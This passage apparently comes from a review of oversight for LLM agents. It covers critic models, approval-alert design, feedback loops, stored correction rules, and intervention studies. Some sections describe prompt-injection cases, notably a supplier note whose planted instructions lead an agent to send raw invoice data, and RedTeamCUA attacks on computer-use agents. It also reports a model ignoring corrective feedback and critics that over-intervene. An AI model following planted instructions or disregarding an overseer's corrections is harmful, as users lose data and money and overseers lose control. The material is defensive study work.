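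Whether a critic's comment helps seems to depend on how easily the person can check it. Moghaddam and Alipour report from the studies they reviewed that explanations reduce over-reliance only when checking the answer takes much less effort than doing the task. Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about security warnings. Warnings often made users trust the agent more, apparently because users saw them as a sign of openness. The effective warnings interrupted the user's work and were easy to verify.

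### What an alert should show

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested what information helps people judge an action. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent reads a supplier's note that contains planted instructions, copies raw invoice rows into a file, and asks for permission to send it. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a permission prompt that describes only this last step gives the user no reason to refuse.

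Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's rules. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The same with exact details, such as the file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, user's instruction and full log of events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
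| The same facts, organised around a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The consequence statement connects the steps. In the auditor scenario, the user learns from it that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that approving the action would send the attachment to the auditor. The statement contains no verdict, so the user still has to compare this outcome with the instruction.

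Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. The further gain from organising them is uncertain, with an adjusted reduction of 7.9 percentage points and a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The statement also did not help when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 of these unsafe requests whether they saw the log or the statement, perhaps because a single sentence may leave out the step that matters. Half of all the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers had more reason to stay alert than most users do.

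The fuller displays took about twice as long to read as the short prompt, which is practical only if alerts are rare. At the median times in this study, an overseer would need about four and a half hours to read 1,000 short prompts, and about seven minutes to read a dozen alerts with consequence statements.

Hossain and colleagues' design starts with the user's original words, so that people don't have to rely on memory. It takes the details of the action from the program's record, because the agent's description may be wrong. It then states the combined consequence, links each claim to the evidence, and marks anything unknown. An alert from a critic also needs to include the critic's reason and a set of choices.

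In the earlier example, the actor is about to buy window shades in a "custom" size for a user who wants 66 by 66 inches. The price and return terms below are invented.

| Part of the alert | Poor alert | Good alert |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Not shown | You asked for: "blackout window shades, 66 by 66 inches" |
| Proposed action | The agent wants to click "Buy Now" | Buy one set of blackout shades for 42 dollars, size option "custom" |
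| Consequence | Not shown | The shop charges your card now and does not take back custom sizes |
| Critic's reason | Possible misalignment, risk 83% | The order contains no measurements (link to the size selected on the page) |
| Choices | Allow / Deny | Choose 66 by 66 inches and show me the order again / Buy as it is / Don't buy / Open the product page |

To answer the poor alert properly, the user would have to open the shop, find the product and work out what is wrong. Most people would instead click "Allow" because they did ask for shades, or "Deny" because 83% sounds high, without judging the order itself. The good alert lets them compare two short facts, the size they asked for and the missing measurements.

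It leaves out the risk score because critics are often badly calibrated, and because users might obey a percentage even though it gives them nothing to check. No study described here has directly compared giving users a score with giving them a reason, so this is an inference from the findings on verification.

The choices matter because "Deny" gives the actor no instructions for what to do next. When the agent in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study asked for approval, four of the twelve participants wanted to propose an alternative instead of accepting or rejecting its suggestion. The first choice in the good alert also brings the revised order back to the user, since the actor could make another mistake while correcting this one. The user still needs the "Buy as it is" option because the critic may be wrong. For example, the size might be in a note to the seller that the critic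 did not read.

An alert is also easier to answer if it covers fewer steps. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, observed that people look for an agent's error by reading its history from the beginning, then correct the faulty step and have the agent redo everything after it. They built a model that places checks during the task to keep the total time low. In a study with 48 participants, these intermediate checks reduced task time by 13.5% compared with checking only at the end, and 39 participants preferred them. The checks are meant to catch errors before much work depends on them, so they can't replace an alert before a purchase.

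### Showing simulated consequences

The consequence in the good alert follows from facts the program can look up, but the important consequences are often further ahead and uncertain. *From Control to Foresight* (He and Lim, 2026) proposes that the agent simulate several possible futures and show them to the user before the user commits to an action.

Their example is a trip with a connecting flight. An ordinary agent proposes a cheap connection with a one-hour layover and asks for approval. The user may accept without thinking about delays or knowing about alternatives. With simulation, the agent would add that the short layover carries a 30% risk from delay, and that a later flight costs 50 dollars more but avoids it. It might also show a flight to a different airport that the user had not considered. The user could then choose between outcomes and might discover a preference they had not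 stated, such as willingness to pay for a safer connection.

A designer has to decide how far ahead to simulate, how many futures to show and how much detail to include. Simulating further ahead can reveal more problems but makes the predictions less reliable, and several futures take longer to compare than one. He and Lim acknowledge that an LLM's simulation may invent outcomes, leave out important dependencies or be too optimistic. The method is more dependable where the program can try the action on a copy of the environment, as it can with code. For example, running a delete command on a copy of a folder would show exactly which files it deletes. There is no such copy of an airline's operations next week, so the 30% would have to come from delay statistics or a model's guess, and the user needs to know which.

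He and Lim's paper sets out a concept and reports no experiment with users. The closest evidence is Hossain and colleagues' study, but their display derived one consequence from recorded events and was always correct. A convincing but false forecast could produce the same misplaced confidence as the green ticks in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' checklist. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing whether people notice when some of their display's consequence statements are deliberately wrong or incomplete. Simulated futures need the same test because some of them will be wrong.

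## Turning human feedback into better attempts

When the overseer stops an action, the actor can use their answer in its next attempt. In the window shades example, "Don't buy" prevents a wrong purchase but leaves the actor to guess the reason. "The order has to state 66 by 66 inches" takes longer to write, but the actor then knows what to change.

### A verdict or an explanation

An actor that fails once may succeed the second time by luck, so a fair test of feedback has to include plain retries. Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seq@K*, made this comparison. In a plain retry, the model sees only the task $x$ and draws each attempt independently, $Y_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)$. With feedback, it also sees its earlier attempts and the feedback $F$ on each:

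$$Y_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, Y_1, F_1, \ldots, Y_{t-1}, F_{t-1})$$

One of their benchmarks has tasks that require specialist knowledge, each with a list of requirements for the grader to check. They took the requirements that a first attempt failed and measured how many of them the best later attempt met. The figures cover five models, with 30 tasks each.

| What the actor received | Failed requirements repaired |
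|---|---|
| Nothing (plain retries) | 36.5% |
| Its earlier answers and the verdict that they failed | 34.4% |
| A critique from a model without the grading list | 36.8% |
| A critique from a model with the grading list | 73.8% |

A critique helped more than a plain retry only when its author knew the requirements. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) found something similar with thirteen models that took turns as student and teacher. A model's own feedback helped it little more than revising without feedback, while the strongest outside teachers produced much larger gains. The overseer's advantage is therefore their knowledge of the task, such as their own preferences, and a vague comment may help no more than simply rejecting the attempt.

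A verdict can be enough when the actor can find the fault itself. On two coding benchmarks, telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 only that its code had failed raised its success rate by 17 to 26 points over plain retries, because it could work out why the code failed. The same verdict changed the success rates of DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash by at most 3.3 points. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) also reports that telling models only whether their answers were correct helped them solve some problems they had failed in four attempts.

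*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) had models revise flawed answers with and without a user's comment. On naturalistic data, a large model resolved the problem in 89% of cases with the comment and 70% without it. A small model resolved it in 53% of cases with the comment and 26% without it. The models could therefore find many of the flaws on their own, but even the large model missed some that the comment pointed out.

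Feedback should also state the specific correction. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) compared this kind of feedback with raw error diagnostics in text-based games. Stating the correction raised success by 44 points for one model and 42 for another, and most of the difference appeared after retries. The same information worked about as well in plain prose as in labelled fields, so an overseer doesn't need to fill in a form.

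More detailed feedback is not always better. In the puzzle experiments of *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking had its highest success rate, 68%, with the most suggestive feedback and one style of prompting. But with chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step, its success rate fell steadily as the feedback became more informative. Two other models did best when the program only saved their progress and prompted them again.

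### How Reflexion gets a lesson out of a failure

Reflexion needs only a verdict, because a model writes the explanation. It uses three components, all of which can be LLMs: an actor, an evaluator $M_e$ and a self-reflection model $M_{sr}$. After attempt $t$, the evaluator scores the trajectory $\tau_t$. The self-reflection model then reads the trajectory, the score and the lessons already in memory, and writes a new lesson:

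$$r_t = M_e(\tau_t), \qquad \mathit{sr}_t = M_{sr}(\tau_t, r_t, \mathit{mem})$$

The program adds $\mathit{sr}_t$ to the memory, and the actor reads it before the next attempt.

The difficulty is working out which step caused the failure, known in reinforcement learning as the credit assignment problem. In a common ALFWorld error, the actor took several steps as if it were holding an object it had never picked up. The self-reflection model can find the mistaken step in the record and note what the actor should have done instead. Shinn and colleagues report that reflection eliminated almost all errors of this kind. The notes also help the actor search a room over several attempts without rechecking the same cupboards.

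ALFWorld signals only when a task is complete, so the program needs another way to detect failure. The version that completed 130 of 134 tasks ended the attempt and started a reflection if the actor got the same response to the same action more than three times in a row, or took more than 30 actions.

On 100 questions from HotPotQA, the program compared each answer with the correct one and gave the actor a yes-or-no verdict. Simply retrying never solved a question that the actor had failed the first time. In one version, the actor received the relevant passages and only had to reason about them. It still answered 39% of the questions wrongly at first, and Reflexion raised its accuracy by 14 points. Shinn and colleagues also tried giving this actor the record of its last attempt without a written lesson. Adding the lesson raised accuracy by 8 points over the record alone, so the actor gained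 from the lesson as well as from seeing what it had done.

These results seem to conflict with the finding that self-written feedback adds little. The difference is probably that ALFWorld responds to every action, so a trajectory contains evidence about the mistake. If a hidden requirement caused the failure, the trajectory may contain no such evidence, and the self-reflection model can only guess. The HotPotQA verdicts also came from an answer key, which a real system would not have.

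### InferAct's three rounds

Fang and colleagues tested whether an actor, a critic and a reviewer with limited time could improve results together. The actor, GPT-4-Turbo, first attempted every task. In each of three further rounds, the critic flagged attempts, the reviewer judged them, and the actor tried again with the feedback.

In each round, the reviewer could examine at most 136 of the 300 WebShop trajectories, 120 of the 300 in HotPotQA and 53 of the 134 in ALFWorld. False alarms counted toward this limit first, so the 53 that InferAct raised on the first WebShop purchases with Llama-3-70B would leave only 83 reviews for the 149 faulty purchases it caught. Attempts in which the actor got stuck went to the reviewer whether or not the critic detected a problem.

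In one set of runs, the actor received only a verdict and used Reflexion to learn from it. In the other, the simulated user, GPT-4-Turbo with access to the correct answer, wrote up to five sentences of advice. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed after three rounds. "InferAct" is the version that outputs a probability.

| Feedback and choice of attempts to review | WebShop | HotPotQA | ALFWorld |
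|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt, no feedback | 30.0 | 57.3 | 64.9 |
| Verdict, best simpler critic | 33.3 | 61.7 | 72.4 |
| Verdict, InferAct | 35.7 | 61.7 | 73.1 |
| Verdict, every attempt reviewed | 39.3 | 66.3 | 75.4 |
| Advice, weakest simpler critic | 37.3 | 66.0 | 77.6 |
| Advice, best simpler critic | 42.7 | 69.3 | 81.3 |
| Advice, InferAct | 47.7 | 70.7 | 85.1 |
| Advice, every attempt reviewed | 57.0 | 80.6 | 87.3 |

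One way to judge the critic is to ask how much of the gain from reviewing everything it preserved. For written advice in WebShop, this is

$$\frac{47.7 - 30.0}{57.0 - 30.0} = \frac{17.7}{27.0} \approx 66\%.$$

The same calculation gives about 58% for HotPotQA and 90% for ALFWorld. So InferAct kept more than half of the benefit in every environment while the reviewer could see fewer than half of the attempts.

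InferAct is only partly responsible for the 90%. Of the 47 ALFWorld tasks that the actor failed at first, it got stuck on 29, and those reached the reviewer regardless of the critic. Even the weakest critic kept about 57% of the gain in ALFWorld, compared with 27% in WebShop. InferAct beat the best simpler critic in each environment by 5.0 points in WebShop, 1.4 in HotPotQA and 3.8 in ALFWorld. The 10.4% improvement in Fang and colleagues' introduction matches InferAct's lead over the weakest critic in WebShop. They did not test a reviewer who picked the same number of attempts at random, which would have shown more directly how much the critic's choices helped.

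The difference between verdicts and advice was larger than the difference between critics. When the reviewer saw every attempt, verdicts raised success by 9 to 11 points and advice by 22 to 27. The actor had the same number of rounds in both cases, so extra attempts can't explain the gap. When InferAct chose which attempts to review, advice on those attempts beat verdicts on every attempt in all environments. An overseer with little time may do better to explain a few rejections than to give a verdict on everything. But explanations take longer to write, and the experiment limited the number of reviews, not the time spent on them.

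Fang and colleagues repeated the WebShop experiment with three people in place of the simulated user, on 100 randomly chosen tasks. The actor completed 33 of these at its first attempt. The table gives the success rates after three rounds:

| Critic | Feedback from GPT-4-Turbo | Feedback from people |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 34.0% | 34.3% |
| Token entropy (best simpler critic with people) | 46.0% | 47.0% |
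| InferAct, probability | 48.0% | 48.3% |
| InferAct, true or false | 49.0% | 50.3% |

Advice from people was about as useful as advice from the model. InferAct beat the best simpler critic by only one to three tasks, which is too small a lead to mean much in a sample of 100. The direct prompt gained almost nothing, likely because it approves most faulty purchases, so the reviewer rarely gets to comment on one.

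### Feedback from someone who knows the answer

The simulated user had instructions not to reveal the solution, but someone who knows the solution can steer the actor towards it without stating it. The people in the smaller study worked from the same instructions, so their results show that GPT-4-Turbo can stand in for a person who knows the solution, but not how it compares with an ordinary user. In Yen and colleagues' experiment, giving the critic the grading list doubled the share of requirements repaired, so this kind of knowledge can account for much of the benefit.

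How unrealistic this is depends on the task. A shopper doesn't know which product is right, but can say that the one in the basket is the wrong size. Someone at home may well know where the soap is. A person who asks a factual question usually doesn't know the answer, so the gain on HotPotQA (23 points when the reviewer saw everything) is the least likely to carry over to real use.

The actor also retried the same tasks. This is reasonable for a purchase, because the program stopped the actor before it spent any money and the user still wants the shades. The rise from 30.0% to 47.7% is therefore evidence that advice helps an agent finish its current task. Fang and colleagues did not test whether advice on one set of tasks helped the actor on a new set.

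### When the actor doesn't follow the advice

Good feedback does not guarantee a good revision. *Feedback Friction* (2025) gave models targeted feedback from a generator that had near-complete correct answers, but the models still failed to fix some of their mistakes. Most of these errors persisted because the models resisted the feedback, and fewer persisted because the feedback was poor.

To examine how revisions fail, Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 compare 842 revisions with the feedback that preceded them. The revisions satisfied none of the outstanding requests in 22% of cases, some in 34% and all in 44%. In coding, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions were identical to the attempt that had just failed, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never resubmitted unchanged code.

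In another case, GPT-5.2 played a side-job adviser instructed to decline off-topic questions. It answered a question about whether AI makes painting irrelevant and was told in feedback that it should have declined. It failed all five attempts, still arguing about painting's relevance in every revision and changing only the side job it recommended, from painting at live events to painting pets and then to commissions.

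A revision that satisfies all the feedback can still fail by breaking a requirement that the previous attempt met. For instance, an actor that corrects the size of the shades could drop the blackout fabric. Yen and colleagues found this mostly in tasks with many requirements. After each revision, the critic should check the whole request again, including the parts that nobody complained about.

Models differ so much in how they use feedback that a designer should test this before choosing an actor. Across 26 combinations of model and benchmark, a model's gain from plain retries had almost no correlation (−0.08) with its gain from feedback. Yen and colleagues simulated choosing a model after trying several on ten coding tasks. On one benchmark, the model that did best with up to five plain attempts solved 70.8% of new tasks when it received feedback, while the model that did best with up to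 three attempts with feedback solved 96.8%.

Replacing the program's record of earlier attempts with a summary made little difference in coding, but lowered success by 14.4 points on medical questions and 7.2 points on research tasks. The summary may have dropped details that the actor needed.

### Keeping corrections for later tasks

The program can save a user's correction so that the user doesn't have to repeat it. It can keep the correction as a note in the actor's prompt, as a rule that runs outside the actor, or as a change to the actor's standing instructions. It can also train the model on corrections, which changes the model's weights.

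The simplest way to use human feedback is to keep adding it to the agent's prompt. *A Flexible Multi-Agent LLM-Human Framework for Fast Human Validated Tool Building* (Daull, Bellot and colleagues, 2025) does this in a system that writes small programs for producing scientific documents. One agent decides which program is needed, a second writes it, a critic tests it, and a fourth stores it in a library, along with a record of programs that proved too hard. A person can step in before or after any agent's turn. Their correction changes the current output and is also added to a feedback section of that agent's prompt for later rounds. The system can choose which corrections to show by criteria such as age and variety.

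Ten data scientists guided the system in one-hour sessions. The system scored highest with partial human involvement, ahead of both full automation and guidance throughout. Daull and colleagues call the experiments preliminary. The scores measured how closely the output resembled existing documents, and the comparison can't separate the effect of remembered corrections from that of the help people gave on the spot.

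#### Rules that an expert approves

A note in a prompt works only if the actor follows it. *Agent Gym* (Ghiasnezhad Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) instead turns corrections into rules that a program applies to the actor's output. The actor stays unchanged, and the system keeps the actor's original output beside the corrected version. The open-source example processes invoices.

Suppose the actor rejects a plumber's invoice because a work authorisation form is missing, although the company doesn't require one for repairs under 500 euros. (This case is invented.) An expert opens the invoice and explains the exception in ordinary language. An LLM reads the explanation along with the company's rules and proposes a condition for the new rule, such as "the vendor is this plumber and the reason for rejection is a missing form". The program then makes three checks:

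1. It verifies that the rule has the right format.
2. It runs the rule on the invoice in question. If the rule doesn't match, the LLM broadens the condition.
3. It runs the rule on a sample of other invoices. If the rule also matches a 3,000-euro job that did need a form, the LLM narrows the condition, for example by adding an upper limit of 500 euros.

The program repeats these checks up to three times. If unintended matches remain, it warns the expert. No rule takes effect until the expert approves it, and the program records who approved it, when, and for which cases.

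An approved rule has a fixed condition, so it always matches the same cases, without an LLM. The correction can be a fixed change to one field, or it can ask an LLM to fill in certain fields or to continue processing an invoice that the actor rejected too early. The plumber's invoice would need an LLM to continue processing it.

The checks made before approval show that a rule matches the intended case and how it behaves on a sample of existing ones. Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues say this guarantees that the rule is correct, but a future invoice could still match by accident, and a corrected value supplied by an LLM can be wrong. The design is careful but still needs testing, because the paper doesn't report whether the rules made invoice processing more accurate and covers only one type of work.

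The rules also don't change the actor itself, so it will make the same mistake on every such invoice and the program will correct it every time. Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues suggest that when a rule applies very often, engineers should build the correction into the actor and retire the rule. Their system does not yet do this automatically.

#### Rewriting the actor's instructions

An LLM can also rewrite the actor's prompt or code after reading a set of attempts and the feedback on them. Nie, Daull and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs*, cite a survey in which only 9% of agent systems used any automated design of this kind. They argue that the method is hard to set up because its success depends on choices that engineers rarely discuss. They used automatic scores, but designers who use human corrections must make the same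 choices.

The starting point is one factor that affects the results, and the better choice differed between two tasks. In a task that involved building a prediction program, starting from several separate functions led to a best result that beat 86.6% of entries on a public leaderboard, compared with 72.7% when starting from a single function. On the second task, starting from a single function did better, beating 75.6% of entries compared with 54.6%.

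Another choice is how much of each trajectory to show the LLM. An LLM rewrote game-playing programs for eight Atari games, either after every move or after a longer stretch of play. Revising after longer stretches worked better in four games, and revising after every move worked better in the other four. A longer record can show that an early move caused a later loss, but the LLM then makes fewer revisions for the same amount of play.

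The designer also has to decide how many examples to show at once. Nie and colleagues tried one, three and five examples per revision on eight reasoning tasks and tested the resulting prompts on new questions. There was no sign that more examples were reliably better. One example gave the highest accuracy on three tasks, three examples on another three, and five on the remaining two. Many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

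These choices also affect each other. In a test of 18 combinations, an LLM rewrote the program around a command-line agent. Scores on new tasks ranged from 33% to 80%, though some of that spread is chance because each score is based on 15 tasks. The top combination solved only 27% of tasks on a related benchmark, where a different combination led with 40%.

Because the model can read only so much text, examples and detail compete for space. If the LLM sees $B$ tasks and $L$ steps from each, the length of its input is roughly

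$$C \approx c_{\text{code}} + B\,(c_{\text{task}} + c_{\text{step}}L),$$

where $c_{\text{code}}$ is the length of the agent's program, $c_{\text{task}}$ the length of a task description and $c_{\text{step}}$ the length of one recorded step. Nie and colleagues found that setting $L$ to about two thirds of $c_{\text{task}}/c_{\text{step}}$ worked well for command-line tasks. When they carried this rule over to software engineering, it came within 0.8 points of the best option they tested at each of five input lengths. A rule derived in the opposite direction was less dependable and once chose a setting that scored 44% when another scored 63%. It is therefore a reasonable place to start, but the designer should still test the result on tasks that the LLM did not see while rewriting.

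#### Lessons that are too general, conflicting or out of date

A stored correction can cause new errors if it covers too much. After the mistake with the window shades, an actor might note "never choose a custom size". This would prevent the same error but also keep the actor from ordering a custom size for a user who needs one. A better note would be "if the request gives measurements, the order must state them". One correction seldom shows how broadly the lesson applies, so either the overseer has to specify this or the program has to test it. The test against other cases in Agent Gym does this for rules. A designer could test a written note similarly, by running stored tasks with and without it and looking for ones that succeed only without it.

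Lessons can also contradict each other, particularly if several people correct the same agent. One accountant may want it to reject invoices without a purchase number, and another may want it to ask the supplier. If both notes are in the prompt, the actor may follow either. Agent Gym checks a new rule for overlaps with existing ones before saving it and applies at most one rule to each part of the output, but somebody still has to decide which accountant is right.

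Others become outdated as prices, suppliers and policies change. Reflexion keeps only its most recent notes, usually one to three, so it discards old lessons even if they are still valid. In Agent Gym, an expert can switch a rule off without deleting it, and the program backs up all the rules before each change. The program doesn't yet detect outdated rules. Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues propose flagging rules that have not matched any case for some time, but a rule that fills in a plumber's old account number would match every month, so it wouldn't be flagged. They also propose tracking whether the corrected results turn out to be right, which would be more likely to catch such a rule. An expiry date on rules about account numbers or prices would also force someone to review them.

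The ability to store lessons also needs protection, because a fraudster who gets a false account number into the rules can profit from every invoice rather than from a single false payment. Agent Gym therefore requires an expert to approve each rule, and its designers recommend a second approval from a manager or administrator in some cases.

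## Letting the critic correct the actor, and testing whether that helps

An actor can often fix a flagged action by itself once it knows what is wrong. Leaving the correction to the critic and the actor saves the overseer's time, but then nobody checks whether the critic was right. A false alarm that a person would have dismissed can make the actor abandon a plan that was working.

### Ways to correct the actor

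Suppose the actor is shopping for the blackout shades again and has selected "custom" instead of 66 by 66 inches. There are four ways to correct it without calling the user:

1. The program blocks the actor's next action, "Buy Now", and the critic explains that the order has no measurements. The actor then proposes something else.
2. The program carries out the action and adds a warning to what the actor reads next. This is too late for a purchase but good enough for opening the wrong product page.
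3. The program undoes the last step and lets the actor try again. This works for a size option but not for a completed order.
4. The critic or a stronger model writes the next action, such as selecting 66 by 66 inches, and the actor carries it out.

In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), the actor itself asks for the undo and must give a reason. It returns to an earlier state with a lesson about what went wrong, so it is less likely to repeat the mistake. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) describes ready-made warnings for problems such as an agent repeating an action. Where these are too general, an LLM writes advice about the specific problem. It recommends only the next step, to avoid constraining the actor too much, and must wait a minimum number of steps before writing more. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) adds a review just before the actor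 submits its work, with one further revision if the adviser considers the attempt off track.

### DeAction in live use

When DeAction blocks an action, its four-part analysis also serves as feedback to the actor, identifying the planted instruction the critic detected or the damage it predicts. Ning and colleagues allowed up to three corrections.

They tested this with three computer-use agents on RedTeamCUA, a set of tasks that plants an attacker's instructions in what the agent sees, and OSWorld, a set of ordinary desktop tasks. GPT-5.1 Instant was the critic throughout. All figures are percentages.

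| Actor | Critic | Attacks that succeeded | Attacked tasks completed | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 60.0 | 44.0 | 42.9 |
| | DeAction | 6.0 | 76.0 | 40.7 |
| OpenAI CUA | None | 42.0 | 82.0 | 26.0 |
| | DeAction | 4.0 | 84.0 | 30.7 |
| OpenCUA-72B | None | 32.0 | 48.0 | 39.0 |
| | Task Shield | 22.0 | 58.0 | 36.6 |
| | InferAct | 22.0 | 70.0 | 36.5 |
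| | DeAction | 2.0 | 60.0 | 39.6 |

DeAction cut successful attacks by at least 90% with every actor, and all three actors completed more of the attacked tasks. The figures for attacked tasks are all multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 tasks, so Claude's 6% attack success rate would be three successful attacks. On ordinary tasks, one actor did slightly worse and two did better, by 1.0 point on average. DeAction therefore seems to protect the actor from attacks without making it much better at ordinary tasks.

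OpenCUA completed more of the attacked tasks with InferAct as critic than with DeAction, but 22% of attacks still succeeded and its score on ordinary tasks fell by 2.5 points. Ning and colleagues suggest that InferAct and Task Shield did worse on ordinary tasks because they flag too many actions, which makes the actor revise actions that were fine.

DeAction flagged 16% of steps. The actor found an acceptable alternative for 78% of these, usually on the first revision. The critic also judges the revisions, so it may have wrongly accepted some of them. DeAction's checks make the average step take about a third longer.

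### An accurate critic that did harm

In *The Intervention Paradox: Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) got much worse results from a different kind of critic. They trained a small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to predict whether the actor would fail its task, using 7,636 recorded steps that were each labelled with the final outcome of their trajectory. On steps from tasks it had not seen, the model reached an AUROC of 0.94. This means that a randomly chosen step from a failed trajectory had a 94% chance of getting a higher risk score than one from a successful trajectory, compared with 50% for guessing.

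In live runs, the critic intervened when it put the risk of failure above 60%. Each attempt allowed up to 15 actions and three interventions. In some runs, the program undid the last action and let the actor retry. In others, the action went ahead, and the actor read a warning that the action might lead to failure and that the actor should reconsider. Vasudev and colleagues tested both methods with the critic's raw probabilities and with recalibrated ones, for a total of four variants. GAIA, one of their benchmarks, has questions that require web research and other tools. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

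| Benchmark | Actor | No critic | With critic (worst to best variant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 49.7 to 54.7 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 66.7 to 70.3 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 34.7 to 38.5 |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9 | 8.9 to 14.5 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 23.3 to 31.1 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 12.2 to 16.7 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8 | 6.9 to 8.6 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 13.4 to 15.8 |
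| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1 | 15.3 to 16.6 |

No variant improved any actor on HotPotQA or GAIA, although GAIA had only 30 tasks. On HotPotQA, even the best variant lowered MiniMax's score by about 26 points. On ALFWorld, where the actors nearly always failed, most variants helped slightly, but three of the 12 combinations did slightly worse than the actor alone. The largest gain was 2.8 points. Vasudev and colleagues treat it as evidence only of the effect's direction, because their test could reliably detect only effects of about four points or more.

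### Recovery and disruption

A critic that intervenes can rescue a task that the actor would have failed, and it can ruin one that the actor would have completed. To measure both, Vasudev and colleagues ran the same $N$ tasks with and without the critic. Say the actor alone fails $F$ tasks and completes $S$. With the critic, $C$ of the failures become successes (recoveries) and $B$ of the successes become failures (disruptions). The success rate then changes by

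$$\Delta = \frac{C - B}{N}.$$

Let $p = F/N$ be the actor's failure rate, $r = C/F$ the recovery rate and $d = B/S$ the disruption rate. Since $C/N = p\,r$ and $B/N = (1-p)\,d$,

$$\Delta = p\,r - (1 - p)\,d.$$

The critic helps if $\Delta$ is positive, which means $p\,r > (1-p)\,d$. Adding $p\,d$ to both sides gives $p\,(r + d) > d$, so the condition is

$$p > p^* = \frac{d}{r + d}.$$

An actor that rarely fails gives the critic few tasks to rescue and many to ruin.

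In a pilot with Qwen-3-8B on 50 ALFWorld tasks, the actor failed 89.3% of the time. The critic rescued 12% of the failures and ruined 56% of the successes, so

$$p^* = \frac{0.56}{0.12 + 0.56} \approx 0.82, \qquad \Delta = 0.893 \times 0.12 - 0.107 \times 0.56 \approx 0.047.$$

The failure rate was above the threshold, and the success rate rose by 4.7 points, even though the critic turned more than half of the actor's successes into failures.

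On HotPotQA, the same actor's failure rate was below the threshold at which the critic helps. In one run of 100 tasks, the actor completed 58 alone. The critic turned 11 of those successes into failures and fixed 7 of the 42 failures, a net loss of four tasks. These counts give $d = 0.19$, $r = 0.17$ and $p^* = 0.53$, while $p$ was only 0.42.

The critic helped in ALFWorld, but less than predicted from the pilot. On all 202 tasks, undoing actions gained 2.1 points with raw probabilities and 1.1 with recalibrated ones. One reason may be that the pilot's rates were based on few successes. The rates are consistent with three runs of the 50 tasks and only 16 successes in total, nine of which the critic turned into failures. With so few successes, the true disruption rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 80%, which would put the threshold between 0.71 and 0.87.

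The formula is correct by definition for the runs used to calculate $p$, $r$ and $d$. Using it to predict results on later tasks assumes that these rates will stay the same, and Vasudev and colleagues tested that assumption only within ALFWorld.

MiniMax's success rate on HotPotQA fell 25.5 points from 64%. Under the formula, a loss that large requires a disruption rate of at least 40%, or more if the critic also rescued some tasks. The paper's table of recovery and disruption counts can't describe these runs, because it lists 61 recoveries and 62 disruptions for MiniMax, which would leave its success rate almost unchanged.

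### Interventions that come too early

Vasudev and colleagues found that every disruption occurred on a task the actor had completed at step 0 or 1 when working alone. For example, Qwen-3-8B alone immediately gave the correct answer to a question about which star of the sitcom "Roseanne" appears in "Scream 2". When the critic objected to that answer, the actor began to search, which triggered another intervention, and the actor eventually ran out of steps without answering. MiniMax left 3.3% of HotPotQA questions unanswered when working alone and 46.1% with the critic.

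They recommend blocking interventions during the first two steps. On HotPotQA, Qwen scored 53% under a stricter rule that allowed interventions only after step 5, compared with 51% with the unrestricted critic in the same test and 57% without a critic. Late interventions can't affect a question the actor answers immediately, so the remaining four-point loss must come from chance or some other kind of harm.

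The advice doesn't carry over to ALFWorld, where every task takes more than two steps. Undoing only late actions lowered Qwen's score from 5.8% to 4.3%, while undoing actions at any point raised it to between 6.9% and 7.9%. Waiting can also make a correction useless. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1,184 failed runs by command-line agents. Half had made their decisive error by step 7 and were beyond recovery by around step 12, but the first visible failure came only around step 16.

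LLMs seem inclined to step in early. Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistants Overassist*, had models and people read a student's reasoning a few words at a time and decide whether to help. The student was a small LLM. On 30 brain teasers, the models stepped in 94% of the time, on average after reading 24% of the reasoning, while people stepped in 74% of the time, after reading 74% of it. The student would have solved six of the puzzles without help, and on these the models interrupted it 72% of the time and people 37%.

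When the models knew in advance whether the student would succeed, they left all the correct solutions alone. Their early interruptions therefore came from not knowing the outcome, and a critic in live use doesn't know it either. The study had 50 human participants, 25 of them without advance knowledge. It concerned tutoring, where a helper may hold back to let the student learn, so people might step in sooner when their own money is at stake.

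### Thresholds, timing and wording

Raising the threshold did not solve the problem. Vasudev and colleagues tried six thresholds between 0.4 and 0.9 for a critic that undid Qwen's actions on HotPotQA. Success ranged from 43% to 54%, always below the 57% without a critic. The critic reached 51% at its usual threshold, while intervening about as often at random moments gave 49%, so the critic's choice of when to intervene helped very little.

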